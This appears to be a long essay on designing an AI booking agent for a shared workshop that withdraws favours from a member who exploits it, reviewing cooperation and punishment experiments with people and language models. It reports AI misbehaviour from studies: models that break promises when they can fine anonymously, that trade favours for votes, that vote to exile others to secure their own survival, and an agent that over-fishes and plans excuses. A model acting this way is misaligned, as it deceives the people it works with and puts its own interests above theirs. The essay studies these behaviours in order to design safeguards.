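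Some people also punish cooperators. In Bone's experiment, players punished a cooperating partner in 3% to 9% of cases, depending on how strong the two were. Dreber and colleagues describe pairs in which one player punished the other unprovoked and cooperation collapsed. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter found much larger differences in 2008, when they ran the same public goods game with 1,120 people in 16 places. In some, such as Boston and Copenhagen, players punished free riders and rarely anyone else. In others, including Athens and Muscat, players punished free riders and people who had contributed at least as much as the punisher about equally often, and the punishment option did little to increase cooperation.

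Cooperators may have been punished because they had punished someone earlier, or because their generosity made other players look bad. Either way, punishment that raises contributions in one city may not do so in another, and a designer shouldn't assume that members everywhere will see a fine as a request to cooperate.

How people interpret the punisher's motives may matter more than the size of the loss. In *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation* (Alam and Rai, 2025), one player decided whether to keep $20 or split it evenly with another. A third player could then remove $5 or $10 from the first player. In the first experiment, with 950 participants, adding an unpaid punisher did not change how often people shared. When people knew the punisher would receive a bonus for punishing, they shared less often than they did with no punisher.

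Unfair punishment does not seem to fully explain why people shared less when the punisher was paid. In a second experiment, paid punishers punished selfish players 72% of the time, compared with 51% for unpaid punishers, but they also punished players who had shared 23% of the time, compared with 8%. Yet sharing fell in the first round with a paid punisher, before players could have experienced this unfairness. In a third experiment, Alam and Rai programmed the game so that keeping everything always led to punishment and sharing never did. Sharing increased over eight rounds, but it remained lower among people who thought the punisher was being paid. Telling players in advance that the punisher could act only against someone who had kept all the money helped most.

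People did not anticipate these effects. When Alam and Rai asked the players who could be punished to choose a punisher, 42.5% chose a paid one, 24.5% an unpaid one and 33% none. Those who chose a paid punisher able to punish severely reduced their own earnings by about a fifth compared with having no punisher. Members of a workshop might similarly vote for an agent that collects fines, and then find that everyone cooperates less.

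Withdrawing help can also benefit whoever withdraws it. When the agent stops giving Ruben its slots, it can finish more repair jobs, and he may suspect that it labelled him a defector to get its time back. Alam and Rai did not test withdrawals, but their results suggest two precautions. The agent could offer some of the recovered slots to other members. It could also publish a rule that only members who keep slots they don't need can lose its favours, so that Ana knows she is safe if she releases hers.

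### An AI in place of a human partner

In nearly all of these experiments, people were responding to other people, or thought they might be. Hilbe and colleagues used computer programs but did not tell the students. The best evidence that the results apply to an AI is the experiment by Wang, Song and colleagues described at the start, in which fair AI agents that sometimes defected drew about as much cooperation as humans did. An AI agent can therefore withhold cooperation without driving people away, at least in a short game between strangers.

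The results on winning defectors back are less likely to carry over to an AI agent. Bone's defectors often returned to cooperation after a partner cooperated with them, perhaps partly because they felt guilty or wanted to be fair. The American players in Karpus's experiment were more willing to exploit an AI than a person, and if Ruben feels no guilt about exploiting the agent, its patience will change his behaviour less than a friend's would. The agent therefore has more need than a human partner to make its favours conditional, and it should not expect one generous week to make him cooperate again.

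The popularity of withdrawal among people is also weak evidence that an AI should prefer it. People often withhold help because they fear what would happen if they objected openly. Punishment by an AI can still lead people to retaliate against others, even though a calendar program cannot itself be hit or shouted into silence. Someone who wants revenge on the agent can damage the laser cutter, abuse the staff or take it out on the member who reported them. The agent would also be in the position of Bone's strong players, the only ones whose punishments provoked retaliation, since it controls the bookings and Ruben can do little to it directly.

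The agent has some advantages over the people in these studies. It can keep an accurate record of who released which slots, explain its decisions and respond in proportion to what someone has done. It doesn't need to enjoy punishing or to save face. It can also withdraw favours from Ruben without reducing its contribution to anything the members share, so the argument for punishing free riders in groups is weak in his case. It would be stronger if he were taking glue from the common store.

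None of the experiments tested taking away the protections that a defector should keep. People lost a few dollars or euros, or had to pick up their own books. Nobody in Cologne had to decide whether to warn a litterer standing too close to the platform edge as a train arrived. The evidence that withholding favours can sustain cooperation therefore doesn't show that withholding such a warning would add anything, and it doesn't justify an agent in no longer caring whether it hurts the defector.

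## What experiments with artificial agents show

Researchers can run artificial agents through thousands of games, many more than people can play in an hour or two in a laboratory, and watch how responses to defection develop. Most of these agents pursue only their own payoff, which makes them more like Ruben than like a considerate agent, so experiments with them can help show whether withdrawal or a fine deters a selfish player.

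### Learning to choose partners

Anastassacos and colleagues, whose agents learned to exploit cooperators, also studied what happened as training continued. At the start of every round, each agent saw every other agent's last move and picked one agent to play the prisoner's dilemma with, using the payoffs in the workshop table. The chosen agent could not refuse. Because the agents could see only one past move, they had four possible strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat, or the reverse of tit-for-tat.

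The agents trained over many episodes, each a batch of rounds from which they learned. For about 2,500 episodes, almost everyone defected. Exploitation of cooperators then became more common, but fell steeply from about episode 5,000 as more agents learned to defect against partners who had defected. By episode 10,000, mutual cooperation was the most common result, and 90% of chosen partners had cooperated in their previous game. After about 15,000 episodes, a large majority of games ended in mutual cooperation. When the computer paired agents at random instead, they soon learned to defect and never stopped.

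These agents withheld cooperation by avoiding defectors when choosing partners and by defecting on any defector that chose them. Avoidance alone could not have protected cooperators, because a defector could always choose a cooperator, who then had to play. The workshop agent is better protected because it can turn down Ruben's requests.

In the third of the four phases that Anastassacos and colleagues distinguish, agents that always cooperated earned the most, ahead of the tit-for-tat players, which retaliated against defectors. Other agents tended to choose the constant cooperators, which also benefited because the tit-for-tat players discouraged defection. The society cooperated less when agents tried random moves more often, but when they tried too few, it had not learned to cooperate even after twice as many episodes.

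### Learning to fine defectors

Dasgupta and Musolesi (2023) later studied a version with fines in *Investigating the Impact of Direct Punishment on the Emergence of Cooperation*. They trained groups of five agents for 2,000 episodes of ten rounds each and repeated every experiment twenty times. After each round of the prisoner's dilemma, agents could punish their own partner, an agent in another pair, or either, depending on the experiment. In some experiments, agents also chose their partners using a public reputation score. Cooperating added 1 to an agent's score and defecting subtracted 1. Punishing a defector added 2, and punishing a cooperator subtracted 3.

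Each punishment took 3 points from the target and 10 from the punisher. If the target had defected, the punisher then received 7 points in one set of experiments, for a net loss of 3, and 12 in the other, for a net gain of 2.

When agents lost 3 points for punishing a defector, no group learned to punish and every group ended up defecting. This happened even though punishing improved an agent's reputation and agents could choose partners by reputation. When agents made a net gain from punishing a defector, every group learned to cooperate.

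The unprofitable fine was inefficient because the punisher gave up 3 points to take 3, a much worse rate than in most experiments with people. These results therefore don't show that selfish learners would never adopt a more efficient fine. The profitable fine poses a different problem outside a simulation, because somebody has to pay the punisher. Alam and Rai found that people shared less when they knew a punisher would profit, whereas Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents responded only to points, not to the punisher's motives.

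In the early episodes, groups that could punish only their own partners punished more than any other groups. Much of this punishment fell on cooperators, which discouraged cooperation. From about episode 140, agents began to learn that punishing defectors benefited them, and by about episode 265 they had stopped punishing cooperators. Cooperation then rose quickly at about episode 350. As defectors became rare, agents had fewer chances to benefit from punishing, and the pressure on the remaining defectors eased. About a tenth of the population continued to defect.

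Some of the early injustice probably came from experimentation, since the agents began by choosing at random almost nine times out of ten. That is acceptable in a simulation, but a workshop agent that learned when to fine people by trial and error would be experimenting on members like Ana.

Groups whose members could punish agents in other pairs cooperated more than groups whose members could punish only their partners. Groups whose members could do both cooperated most but earned the least, because they never completely stopped punishing cooperators and had twice as many occasions to do it. The highest total reward went to groups whose members could choose their partners and punish only those partners. Partner choice raised cooperation a little in these groups and smoothed out a cycle in which free-riding grew, drew punishment and shrank again.

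### Why partner choice was enough in only one of the studies

Partner choice produced cooperation in the first study, but not in the second when fines were unprofitable. The second study did not test partner choice on its own, because all six of its main combinations included punishment and a separate experiment removed both punishment and partner choice. It came closest with the groups that could choose partners and had learned not to use their unprofitable fines.

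Those groups faced a much weaker threat of losing partners. Anastassacos's agents chose partners again every round, so they could lose one immediately after defecting. Dasgupta and Musolesi's agents chose once and then played ten rounds together. They also discounted the future more heavily, with a factor of 0.9 per step compared with 0.99 for Anastassacos's agents. At 0.9, a loss ten steps away counts for about 35% of its full value, while at 0.99 a loss one step away counts for 99%.

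Reputation also worked differently. In the earlier study it depended on a single move, but in the later one it was a score that accumulated over an agent's lifetime. An agent with a score of 50 could defect and still have 49, so one defection would hardly deter others.

The length of training may also have mattered. Anastassacos's agents were still mostly defecting after 2,000 episodes, which is when Dasgupta and Musolesi's later study stopped. This explanation is less certain because Dasgupta and Musolesi report that 2,000 episodes was long enough for their agents' behaviour to settle, and an episode in one study is not equivalent to an episode in the other. Neither paper varies these features one at a time.

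For the workshop, the differences suggest that withdrawal should follow soon after a defection and depend on recent conduct. If the agent reviewed Ruben's behaviour only every ten weeks, or averaged it over five years of membership, he could defect for a long time before losing anything.

### Language models with the power to fine

The learners in both studies were small neural networks that started with no knowledge of cooperation. Researchers have since turned to language models, whose training text includes a great deal about it. *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025) adapts Gürerk, Irlenbusch and Rockenbach's experiment on people. Seven copies of a model played a public goods game for 15 rounds. In each round, every copy received 20 tokens and joined one of two groups, each with its own common pot. Members of one group could spend a token to take 3 from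 another member or to give another member 1. Members of the other group could do neither.

The table shows some of the results. Free riders are agents that contributed 5 tokens or fewer. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran each model five times, except o1-preview and o3-mini at its high setting, which they ran once each.

| Player | Average contribution out of 20 | Chose the group with fines and rewards | Free riders | Fines per reward |
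|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 18.3 | 93% by the end | Almost none by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 100% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 14.9 | 59% | 0% | 0.50 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 14.3 | 98% | 0% | 0.05 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 98% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, high | 12.6 | 70% | 30% | 0.88 |
| o3-mini, medium | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o3-mini, low | 9.3 | 43% | 7% | 0.22 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 48% | 51% | 0.08 |
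| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28% | 69% | 0.60 |

The o1 and o3 reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, contributed less than the other models, and o1-mini's written explanation was that contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. This difference between reasoning and non-reasoning models may not apply to newer models. When *CoopEval* tested six newer models in games played only once, all of them defected, with or without reasoning.

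The four conventional models cooperated with very few fines. Llama gave about sixteen rewards for every fine, and GPT-4o almost never fined anyone, while people used five fines for every three rewards. This fits the earlier calculation that a small reward can deter as well as a fine. But members of the group that allowed fines knew that others could fine them, and the experiment had no version with rewards alone, so the threat may still have influenced them. Access to fines was not enough by itself to ensure full cooperation, since o3-mini at its medium setting always joined that group but contributed only about half its tokens.

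In other models, adding fines made contributions fall. In *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, Teo (2026) tested six sizes of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 model in groups of four over ten rounds. Players could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. In the comparable human experiments, this option raised final-round contributions by about 12 tokens out of 20. In the models, it lowered them at every size, by 0.25 to 2.32 tokens.

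One reason may be that the models often punished the wrong players. At three of the six sizes, agents that contributed more also received more punishment. The largest model, with 32 billion parameters, punished low contributors more, but its contributions still fell by half a token. Unlike people who punish cooperators out of revenge, the models were not retaliating. Being punished in one round had almost no relation to punishing someone in the next, and two of the models were already biased against high contributors in the first round. Calling the fine a "fee" or a "deduction" made no consistent difference.

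Teo cautions that the targeting results changed with the wording and the size of the model. The program that read the agents' replies also recorded zero punishment for any reply it could not interpret, so the true amount of punishment may have been higher. These are small models from an old family, and a current model might target defectors much more accurately. Even so, a designer can't assume that a language model with the power to fine will use it on defectors.

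### One manager with fines and rewards

The workshop agent is more like a manager than a player among equals. Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, let one of five agents see every contribution and spend up to 10 tokens on fines and up to 10 on rewards each round. Each token spent on a fine took 3 tokens from another agent, and each token spent on a reward gave another agent 3. They tested six models from different companies and told each to maximise its own earnings.

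Seyedin and colleagues' most striking result is that xAI's Grok 3 cooperated 16% of the time without a manager and 100% with one. Alibaba's Qwen Plus went from 0% to between 56% and 76%, depending on how the group picked its manager. They credit the manager's power to enforce cooperation, but in this comparison only the groups with a manager could send one another messages. In a separate experiment, messages without a manager raised Grok's cooperation to 95% and Qwen's to 62%, so most of the improvement may have come from talking. The measure is also generous, because an agent that contributed one token out of 20 counted as cooperating.

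Groups that mixed five different models, all of which could send messages, provide a fairer comparison. With an elected manager, these groups cooperated 99% to 100% of the time. Without one, cooperation fell by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mix that included Qwen, but barely fell in the mix without Qwen. When Qwen and Grok were both present, they drifted towards contributing nothing by the twentieth round. A single defector was easier to contain, as four copies of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and one Qwen kept cooperation at 99.5% without a manager.

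This is some evidence that a central authority helps when a group has more than one defector. It doesn't show that the fines caused the improvement, because the manager could also pay rewards, and a manager who stops rewarding someone is only withdrawing help. Seyedin and colleagues ran five trials of each arrangement and don't report how much the results varied between trials. They also note that their agents could not leave.

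The power to fine also brought problems. When the manager's job came with a salary of 5 tokens a round, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok began privately offering favours for votes, which they had not done before, and Qwen's offers more than doubled. When managers could fine anonymously, GPT-4o, Claude and Grok began to break some of their promises about contributions, though in fewer than 5% of messages. They broke none when everyone could see who had been fined and why. If the workshop's owner lets the agent charge fines, the agent should announce each one with its reason and keep none of the money.

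### Rules and messages alongside fines

Agents may also need to agree on what they are enforcing. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*, gave language models a shared, renewable resource, described to them as a lake with fish. Each agent decided how hard to fish and could punish another at a loss to itself. The agents saw how well some of the others were doing. At the end of each round, they proposed a rule for the group and voted on it. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when any agent starved, or after 50 rounds.

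When fish were plentiful, groups of DeepSeek-R1 agents often lasted close to the full 50 rounds, while groups of GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 agents usually lasted about 30. For three of the models, Gupta and colleagues then removed voting on a rule, learning from others' success, or both. Groups with neither lasted 16.2 rounds on average, those with only learning lasted 17.6, and those with only voting lasted 27.1. Agents could still punish each other in all of these versions, so the power to punish did little to save groups that had no shared rule.

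In another of the paper's tests, removing punishment made cooperation collapse sooner, but the agents were simple programs following fixed formulas. The paper did not test the language models without punishment, so it does not show how much they depended on punishment.

A shared rule is something the workshop can supply without fining anyone, simply by telling Ruben what it expects of members.

### Direct comparisons of withholding and paying

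None of the studies so far compares withdrawal with fines in the same agents while keeping everything else equal. The closest is *CoopEval*, in which Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues compared four methods of sustaining cooperation among language models in four games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a three-player public goods game. Two of the methods, repetition and reputation, rely on withholding cooperation after a defection. In repetition, the same players meet again, and in reputation, players meet new partners who can see their record. The other two methods, contracts and mediation, settle the consequences before anyone moves.

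In a contract, players agree on payments that depend on what they do. In *CoopEval*'s prisoner's dilemma, two cooperators get 2 each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 3 while the cooperator gets 0. Suppose the players agree that anyone who defects will pay the other 1.5. A lone defector then gets 1.5, less than the 2 from mutual cooperation, and the cooperator gets 1.5 instead of 0. If both defect, the payments cancel out and each still gets 1. Each player now does better by cooperating, whatever the other does.

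In mediation, players may let a third party, the mediator, choose their moves according to a plan everyone knows in advance. The mediator might cooperate for both players if both sign up, but defect for a player who signs up alone. A player who stays out to exploit the other then gets a payoff of at most 1, while two who sign up get 2 each.

Contracts and mediation worked best. Cooperation based on repetition fell sharply when players faced varied partners. The success of contracts is weaker evidence for imposing costs than it first appears, because players agree to the penalty beforehand, much as a workshop visitor might agree to leave a deposit at the desk. Mediation also did well, though it takes nothing from defectors except the cooperation they hoped to exploit, which suggests that timing matters more than harshness. The Monday deadline for releasing slots, described earlier, would work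 similarly.

Expelling someone is another way to withdraw cooperation. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse* (2026) let language models vote on whom to exile from a community around a lake. They voted because the lake could not support everybody, not to punish defection. With seven of the eight models, agents put their own survival ahead of another agent's. They accepted their own removal in 4% of votes when resources were abundant and 34% when the shortage was fatal. Telling them that a removed agent would leave unharmed hardly changed their votes against others, but telling them what to want did. If an agent's willingness to exclude people depends so much on its instructions, the instructions need to state whom it may exclude and for what.

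Refusing favours may also be too weak when a defector takes directly from a shared stock. In *Social Priors* (2026), a fifth agent, trained to behave antisocially, joined four that could sustain a fishery by themselves. No group with such a member kept the fishery going for the full 12 months. In one run, the antisocial agent caught 30 tons in the first month while the others caught 10 each. When they challenged it, it agreed to take 10 the next time, and it planned excuses before its later catches. Four Claude agents had contained one Qwen in the public goods game, but a free rider there only fails to add to the pot. In the fishery, the defector takes from what the group shares, much like Ruben taking glue from the common store.

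### Almost no human defectors

The defectors in all these experiments were programs. Some studies in the last section had people play with programs, such as the generous and extortionate ones Hilbe and colleagues used, but those programs never fined anyone. So there is hardly any direct evidence on whether a person who exploits an AI agent would respond better to being fined by it or to losing its help.

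Language models are unreliable stand-ins for that person. *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026) compared games with a fixed partner and games in which partners changed. People cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% when partners changed. A Qwen model cooperated in every round of both, and Microsoft's Phi cooperated more when partners changed (50%) than with a fixed partner (28%). A threat to end a relationship works only on someone who behaves differently when there is a relationship to lose, as people do and most of these models did not.

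People contribute less over time in public goods games when nobody can punish, but *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) found this decline in only one of twelve models. A simple formula that matched its contributions to other players' was better at reproducing the decline, with its contributions falling from 48% of its money to 7%. In the prisoner's dilemma, every model cooperated either far more than people do or not at all.

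The models also disagree about what to do when a game is about to end. In *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory*, Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2025) tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large in ten-round games with no fines, where the models knew which round was the last. They saw a drift towards defection near the end. Teo's largest Qwen model nearly always kept contributing its usual amount, even when it was told that the round was the last. A designer who tested the workshop agent against Qwen would conclude that members behave well in their final week, but might conclude the opposite after testing it against GPT-4o.

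When Seyedin and colleagues told some agents that the other players were human, five of the six models cooperated about as much as before. By contrast, the American players in Karpus's study treated people and machines very differently.

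## Building the rule and testing it

There is so little direct evidence about how people would respond that a designer needs a rule that won't injure Ruben if it is wrong about him. The designer also has to test that rule directly instead of relying on results from other settings.

### Deciding that someone has defected

The agent should define defection by its effect, not by a list of actions. If members have to release some slots every week, Ruben can release the 3 a.m. Sunday slot, which nobody wants, and keep the rest. Ana would break the same rule in a week when she had no bookings to release.

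The debit that Lerer and Peysakhovich use avoids both mistakes because it measures what a member gained. Their cooperative policy gives the players the highest total, so if Ruben gains 1 point by departing from it, the others must lose at least 1 point between them. But this holds only for the people included in the total. Their games had two players, so a workshop that copied that setup would count the agent's losses and miss Ana's.

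The agent needs memory to do this. In both of Lerer and Peysakhovich's games, an agent that sees only the current screen cannot maintain cooperation, because the screen doesn't show what the partner did earlier. An agent built on a language model has the same problem if it remembers nothing between conversations, so it should keep the running total in a separate record.

The designer then has to decide how much evidence is enough. Suppose one member in ten is a defector, a defector's record looks bad in 90% of weeks, and an honest member's looks bad in 5% because of forgotten releases and software faults. After one bad week, the chance that a member is a defector is 67%. After two in a row it is 97%, if errors in different weeks are independent. But a broken calendar fails every week, so the agent may learn almost nothing new from a second bad week. It would learn more by asking Ruben whether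 his releases are going through, which takes only one message.

### Is the warning a threat?

If Ruben's answer doesn't explain the missing slots, the agent should tell him what it has seen, what it expects of him and what it will stop doing. The prospect of losing favours can't deter someone who doesn't know about it. But "release your spare slots or I will stop giving up mine" sounds like a threat, and people often use threats to coerce one another.

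In *Coercion* (1969), Robert Nozick distinguished threats from offers by comparing a proposal's consequences with the normal and expected course of events. A proposal is a threat if refusing it would leave you worse off than you would be in that course, and an offer if accepting it would leave you better off. Nozick noticed that "expected" can mean either what we predict or what morality requires. Suppose a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip today's beating in return for some task. This is an offer compared with what the slave predicts, but a threat compared with what the owner ought to do. Or suppose a drug dealer who usually sells to an addict for money demands that the addict beat somebody up instead. This is a threat compared with the usual sale, but not compared with what morality requires, since nobody is obliged to sell the drug. Nozick suggested using whichever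 course the recipient prefers, which makes both proposals threats.

Ruben predicts that the agent will keep giving way, which is worth 4 points a week to him. The agent is morally free to keep its slots, which would leave him with 1 point. He prefers that the agent keep giving way, so on Nozick's suggestion the agent is threatening him. That doesn't make the announcement wrong, just as a shopkeeper may threaten to call the police on a thief. The agent may keep its slots, and it is asking Ruben only to do his part in the arrangement he has been exploiting. The announcement would be much harder to defend if the agent used the same slots to make him vote for a bigger repair budget.

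The designer can avoid the threat by telling members when they join that the agent gives up slots only to people who release theirs. Members then have no reason to expect unconditional generosity, so each week's proposal is an offer of 3 points instead of 1. Ruben is used to something better. A notice period can gradually change what he expects, though the notice itself will be bad news.

If a defector is still owed a protection, an agent that says it will withhold it is threatening him, even if it announced the policy well in advance. For example, an agent that had said for years that it would let uncooperative members catch fire without warning them would still be threatening them, because morality requires the warning regardless of what they have learned to expect.

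Nozick also distinguished threats from warnings. An employer who says that a union would make him close the business is warning the workers if a union would make it unprofitable, but threatening them if he would close it just to defeat the union. The agent has its own use for its slots because the repair orders are late, so it can honestly tell Ruben that it will need them back, whether or not this changes his behaviour.

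### Removing help and nothing else

The agent should remove help in steps, starting with favours that affect only Ruben's hobby projects. It might first take away his first pick of the free slots, then stop giving up its own slots, and finally stop reordering his plywood. A small step gives an honest member time to object before losing much, but it has to last longer to have the same effect. If the agent wants Ruben to lose more than 1.5 times a debit of 1 point, one week without its slots is enough, since he loses 2 points. Removing a favour worth 0.5 points a week would take four weeks, ignoring discounting. The steps shouldn't be so small that he can go on defecting for months without noticing them.

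The harm weight should stay the same throughout. The safest way to ensure this is to keep the part of the program that responds to defectors from accessing it. That part can lower Ruben's help weight, but his harm weight comes from a table that applies to every member, as do the warnings and other protections that make up the floor. A programmer who later wanted to treat him more harshly would have to change the table for everyone, and somebody would probably notice.

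Neither weight should go below zero. Richens and colleagues multiply harm by 1 + λ, where the programmer can set λ to any value. They call an agent with a negative λ "harm seeking" because it will give up some of a person's welfare to harm them more. A designer can prevent this with one line of code that replaces any negative weight with zero. The line has to apply to the help weight too, and if the agent learns its weights, it has to run after every update.

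### Ending the withdrawal

Every withdrawal should have an end date, because if withdrawals are permanent, the number of honest members wrongly cut off keeps growing. If the agent wrongly accuses 5% of the honest members it is helping each week, one-week withdrawals leave about 5% of honest members without help at any time, and four-week withdrawals leave about 17%.

The designer also has to decide whether the agent returns to cooperation automatically or waits for Ruben to cooperate first, as tit-for-tat does. Waiting protects the agent from a persistent defector, but if both sides wait, they may never cooperate again. An automatic return avoids this, and the agent loses at most a few slots each time it tests him. If he defects again, the next withdrawal can be longer. He should also be able to end a withdrawal early by releasing his slots or showing that the agent made a mistake.

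Finally, the agent should record each decision for a person to review. The record should include the estimated debit, the evidence, any explanation Ruben gave, the help the agent removed and the date the agent will restore it. It should also list the milder responses the agent considered, because a reviewer who sees only the chosen response can't tell whether it was necessary. The reviewer must be able to cancel the withdrawal, and should examine a random sample of cases as well as appeals, since people who don't know they have lost something won't appeal.

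### Telling the agent what counts as harm

A constant harm weight protects Ruben only if the agent can tell which losses the weight applies to. Richens and colleagues, who measure harm against a default action, give the example of an assistant that manages an $80 investment for Alice. Her expected return is $100, with a standard deviation of $100. The assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a clever trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel and return the $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies by 20, which could turn a $100 loss into a $2,000 loss. One that penalises variability never makes the $10 trade, and may shrink or cancel the investment, because it treats losses due to the market as if it had caused them. One that penalises harm never lowers her expected return, and makes the $10 trade if it is cautious enough. If the workshop agent counted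 every loss Ruben might suffer, it could make the second assistant's mistake and keep him off the cutter because he might waste his own plywood.

Richens and colleagues also prove that no score based only on outcomes reliably prevents needless harm. Under fairly weak conditions, some change in the environment will lead an agent using such a score to choose an action that does more harm than an alternative at least as good for the user, even if the agent retrains after the change. So besides a reward when Ruben ends up well, the agent needs a model of which losses it causes.

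Avoiding harm may require giving up only a little benefit. Richens and colleagues applied their method to trial data on the antipsychotic aripiprazole and found that a dose somewhat below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the benefit by 2%.

Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, define harm using a default level of welfare instead of a default action. Roughly, an action harms someone if it causes them to end up below that level when another action would have left them better off. In their example, Batman considers giving Robin a set of golf clubs but keeps them. Robin had no reason to expect the clubs, so the default is not having them, and Batman does no harm. But if Robin has been Batman's caddy for years and has received new clubs every season, the default plausibly includes them, and Batman harms him by keeping them. They make the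 same point about tips, which waiters depend on in the United States but not in much of Europe.

Ruben's free plywood could become like the caddy's clubs. To avoid the problem with the usual-policy baseline, his default should be the 1 point a week he would get without favours, not the 4 points he has been getting. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing a default, and they see that flexibility as an advantage. But a designer may be tempted to misuse it, so the workshop should publish its default before anyone defects.

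That default already includes fire and injury warnings worth half a point. If the agent stops giving them and Ruben drops to 0.5, this is harm under the definition, because Beckers and colleagues allow an omission to be a cause. This makes a default level a convenient way to program the floor. But the definition is too broad to govern everything the agent does. If a power cut spoiled one of Ruben's jobs that the agent could have rescheduled, the agent would count as having harmed him.

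A default action suits the harm weight better, but the designer has to choose it carefully. Beckers and colleagues object that, under Richens's definition, an agent that takes the default action can never do harm. If following the guidelines is the default, a doctor who follows them and triggers a rare allergic reaction would not have harmed the patient. If the workshop's default were "apply the defector rule", nothing the agent did under that rule could count as harming Ruben.

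Richens and colleagues reply that the rival definition gives some counter-intuitive results and is too hard to compute except in simple models with few variables. Beckers and colleagues accept that the general problem is intractable but expect most practical cases to be small enough for a computer to check every possibility, which is probably true of a single booking decision.

### Training an agent on the distinction

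Programmers can't directly set a help weight or harm weight in an agent built on a language model, so researchers have tried to train similar distinctions into such models. In *Moral Alignment for LLM Agents*, Tennant, Hailes and Musolesi (2024) trained a model on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In one version, the model lost 3 points whenever it defected against a partner who had just cooperated. The model could also unlearn an earlier selfish strategy, and some of the moral strategies carried over to other simple games. *MoralReason* (2025) objects that the training and test games were so similar that this transfer is weak evidence of a general principle.

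With the workshop payoffs, this penalty would make exploiting a cooperator worth 4 − 3 = 1 point, against 3 for cooperating. Once Ruben defects, the penalty disappears, so the agent is free to keep its slots. It would also be free to scramble his designs if it had that move and gained by it. Under Tennant and colleagues' reward, a model learns whom it may stop cooperating with, but the reward sets no limit on what it may do to defectors. A designer could add a second penalty for harming anyone, regardless of that person's last move.

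*MoralityGym*, by Rosen, Singh and colleagues (2026), ranks moral rules so that a lower one can hardly ever outweigh a higher one. In one of its 98 simulated dilemmas, a trolley is heading for five people. The agent can do nothing, pull a lever that sends the trolley towards three others, or push one bystander into its path. One ranking puts avoiding personal harm (weight 200) above minimising deaths (weight 1). Under that ranking, doing nothing scores 0.995 on a scale from 0 to 1, pulling the lever scores 0.997 and pushing the bystander scores 0.004.

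This comes close to making the higher rule absolute, but "personal harm" here means harm from a push, so killing three people with a lever doesn't break the rule. A workshop agent does nearly everything through switches and commands, so a rule worded like this would hardly restrain it. Rosen and colleagues found that standard methods for training safe agents had serious limitations on these dilemmas.

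Another approach is to state the distinction in words. Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Alignment and the Projectability of Ethical Personas*, wrote four sets of principles, or constitutions, for a small language model. One is based on duties, and the sixth of its ten articles makes causing harm "morally weightier than allowing harm to occur". A larger model criticised and rewrote harmful answers to fit each constitution. Del Pinal and colleagues then trained the small model on 500 of the rewritten answers and 500 ordinary helpful ones.

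Before this training, more than 90% of the small model's answers to harmful requests were unsafe. Training with any of the constitutions made it much safer, even when the safety examples covered only harassment or only illegal acts. The version trained on duties also agreed more with statements typical of duty-based ethics than the version trained to judge acts by their consequences did.

Nobody tested the sixth article separately, so these results don't show that the model learned to distinguish doing harm from allowing it. Constitutions without such an article also made the model safer. The safety examples were harmful requests, which a model can usually handle by refusing. An agent could learn from them that it must never scramble Ruben's files, but not that it must cancel a job that is about to injure him.

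Models may also ignore principles when following them works against their interests. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) put language models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and public goods games with an explicit moral context. The models often failed to act on that context, especially when doing so lowered their own payoff. A written rule therefore needs support from the surrounding software, which can block a command to delete Ruben's designs even if the model issues it.

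### A bias towards doing nothing

Telling a language model that allowing harm is less serious than doing it may strengthen an existing bias toward inaction. *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (Cheung, Maier and Lieder, 2025) compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. The models were more altruistic than the people when self-interest conflicted with the common good, but they also favoured inaction more strongly when breaking a moral rule would have produced a better result. The preference for inaction reappeared in two further studies with 474 and 491 people, the second using everyday dilemmas adapted from Reddit.

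In the workshop, an altruistic model may give Ruben too much, and once it stops giving, its preference for inaction may keep it from warning him about a fault. An agent that never does anything would pass a test that checks only whether it attacks him, so the test also needs cases where the right choice is to act, such as cancelling the Friday job that the agent scheduled.

Cheung and colleagues found another bias that people did not share. Most of the models tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse depending on how the question was worded. For example, a model might say no to both "Should I stop helping Ruben?" and "Should I continue helping Ruben?", which advises the user to keep helping him in the first case and to stop in the second. A designer can put each case to the model in both forms and send it to a person if the answers contradict each other.

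Comparisons of models with and without the additional training that turns them into chatbots suggest that this training causes both biases. Newer models may differ, so a designer should repeat the test on the model the agent will use.

### Comparing the agent with its absence

To find out whether withdrawal has become harmful, a tester can run the same simulated weeks with a considerate agent, with an agent that has withdrawn its help, and with no agent. Ruben should follow a fixed script in all three runs, taking every slot and releasing none, so that changes in his behaviour don't obscure the effect of the agent's behaviour. If he does worse when the agent withdraws its help than when there is no agent, the withdrawal has imposed a loss on him.

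The table gives invented results in points per week. It includes two faulty versions of the withdrawal, one that vents fumes while Ruben is in the room and one that scrambles his designs.

| Simulated agent | Ruben | Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Considerate | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Help withdrawn, as designed | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| Help withdrawn, fumes vented | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Help withdrawn, designs scrambled | 0.2 | 2.8 |
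| Absent | 0.5 | 1.5 |

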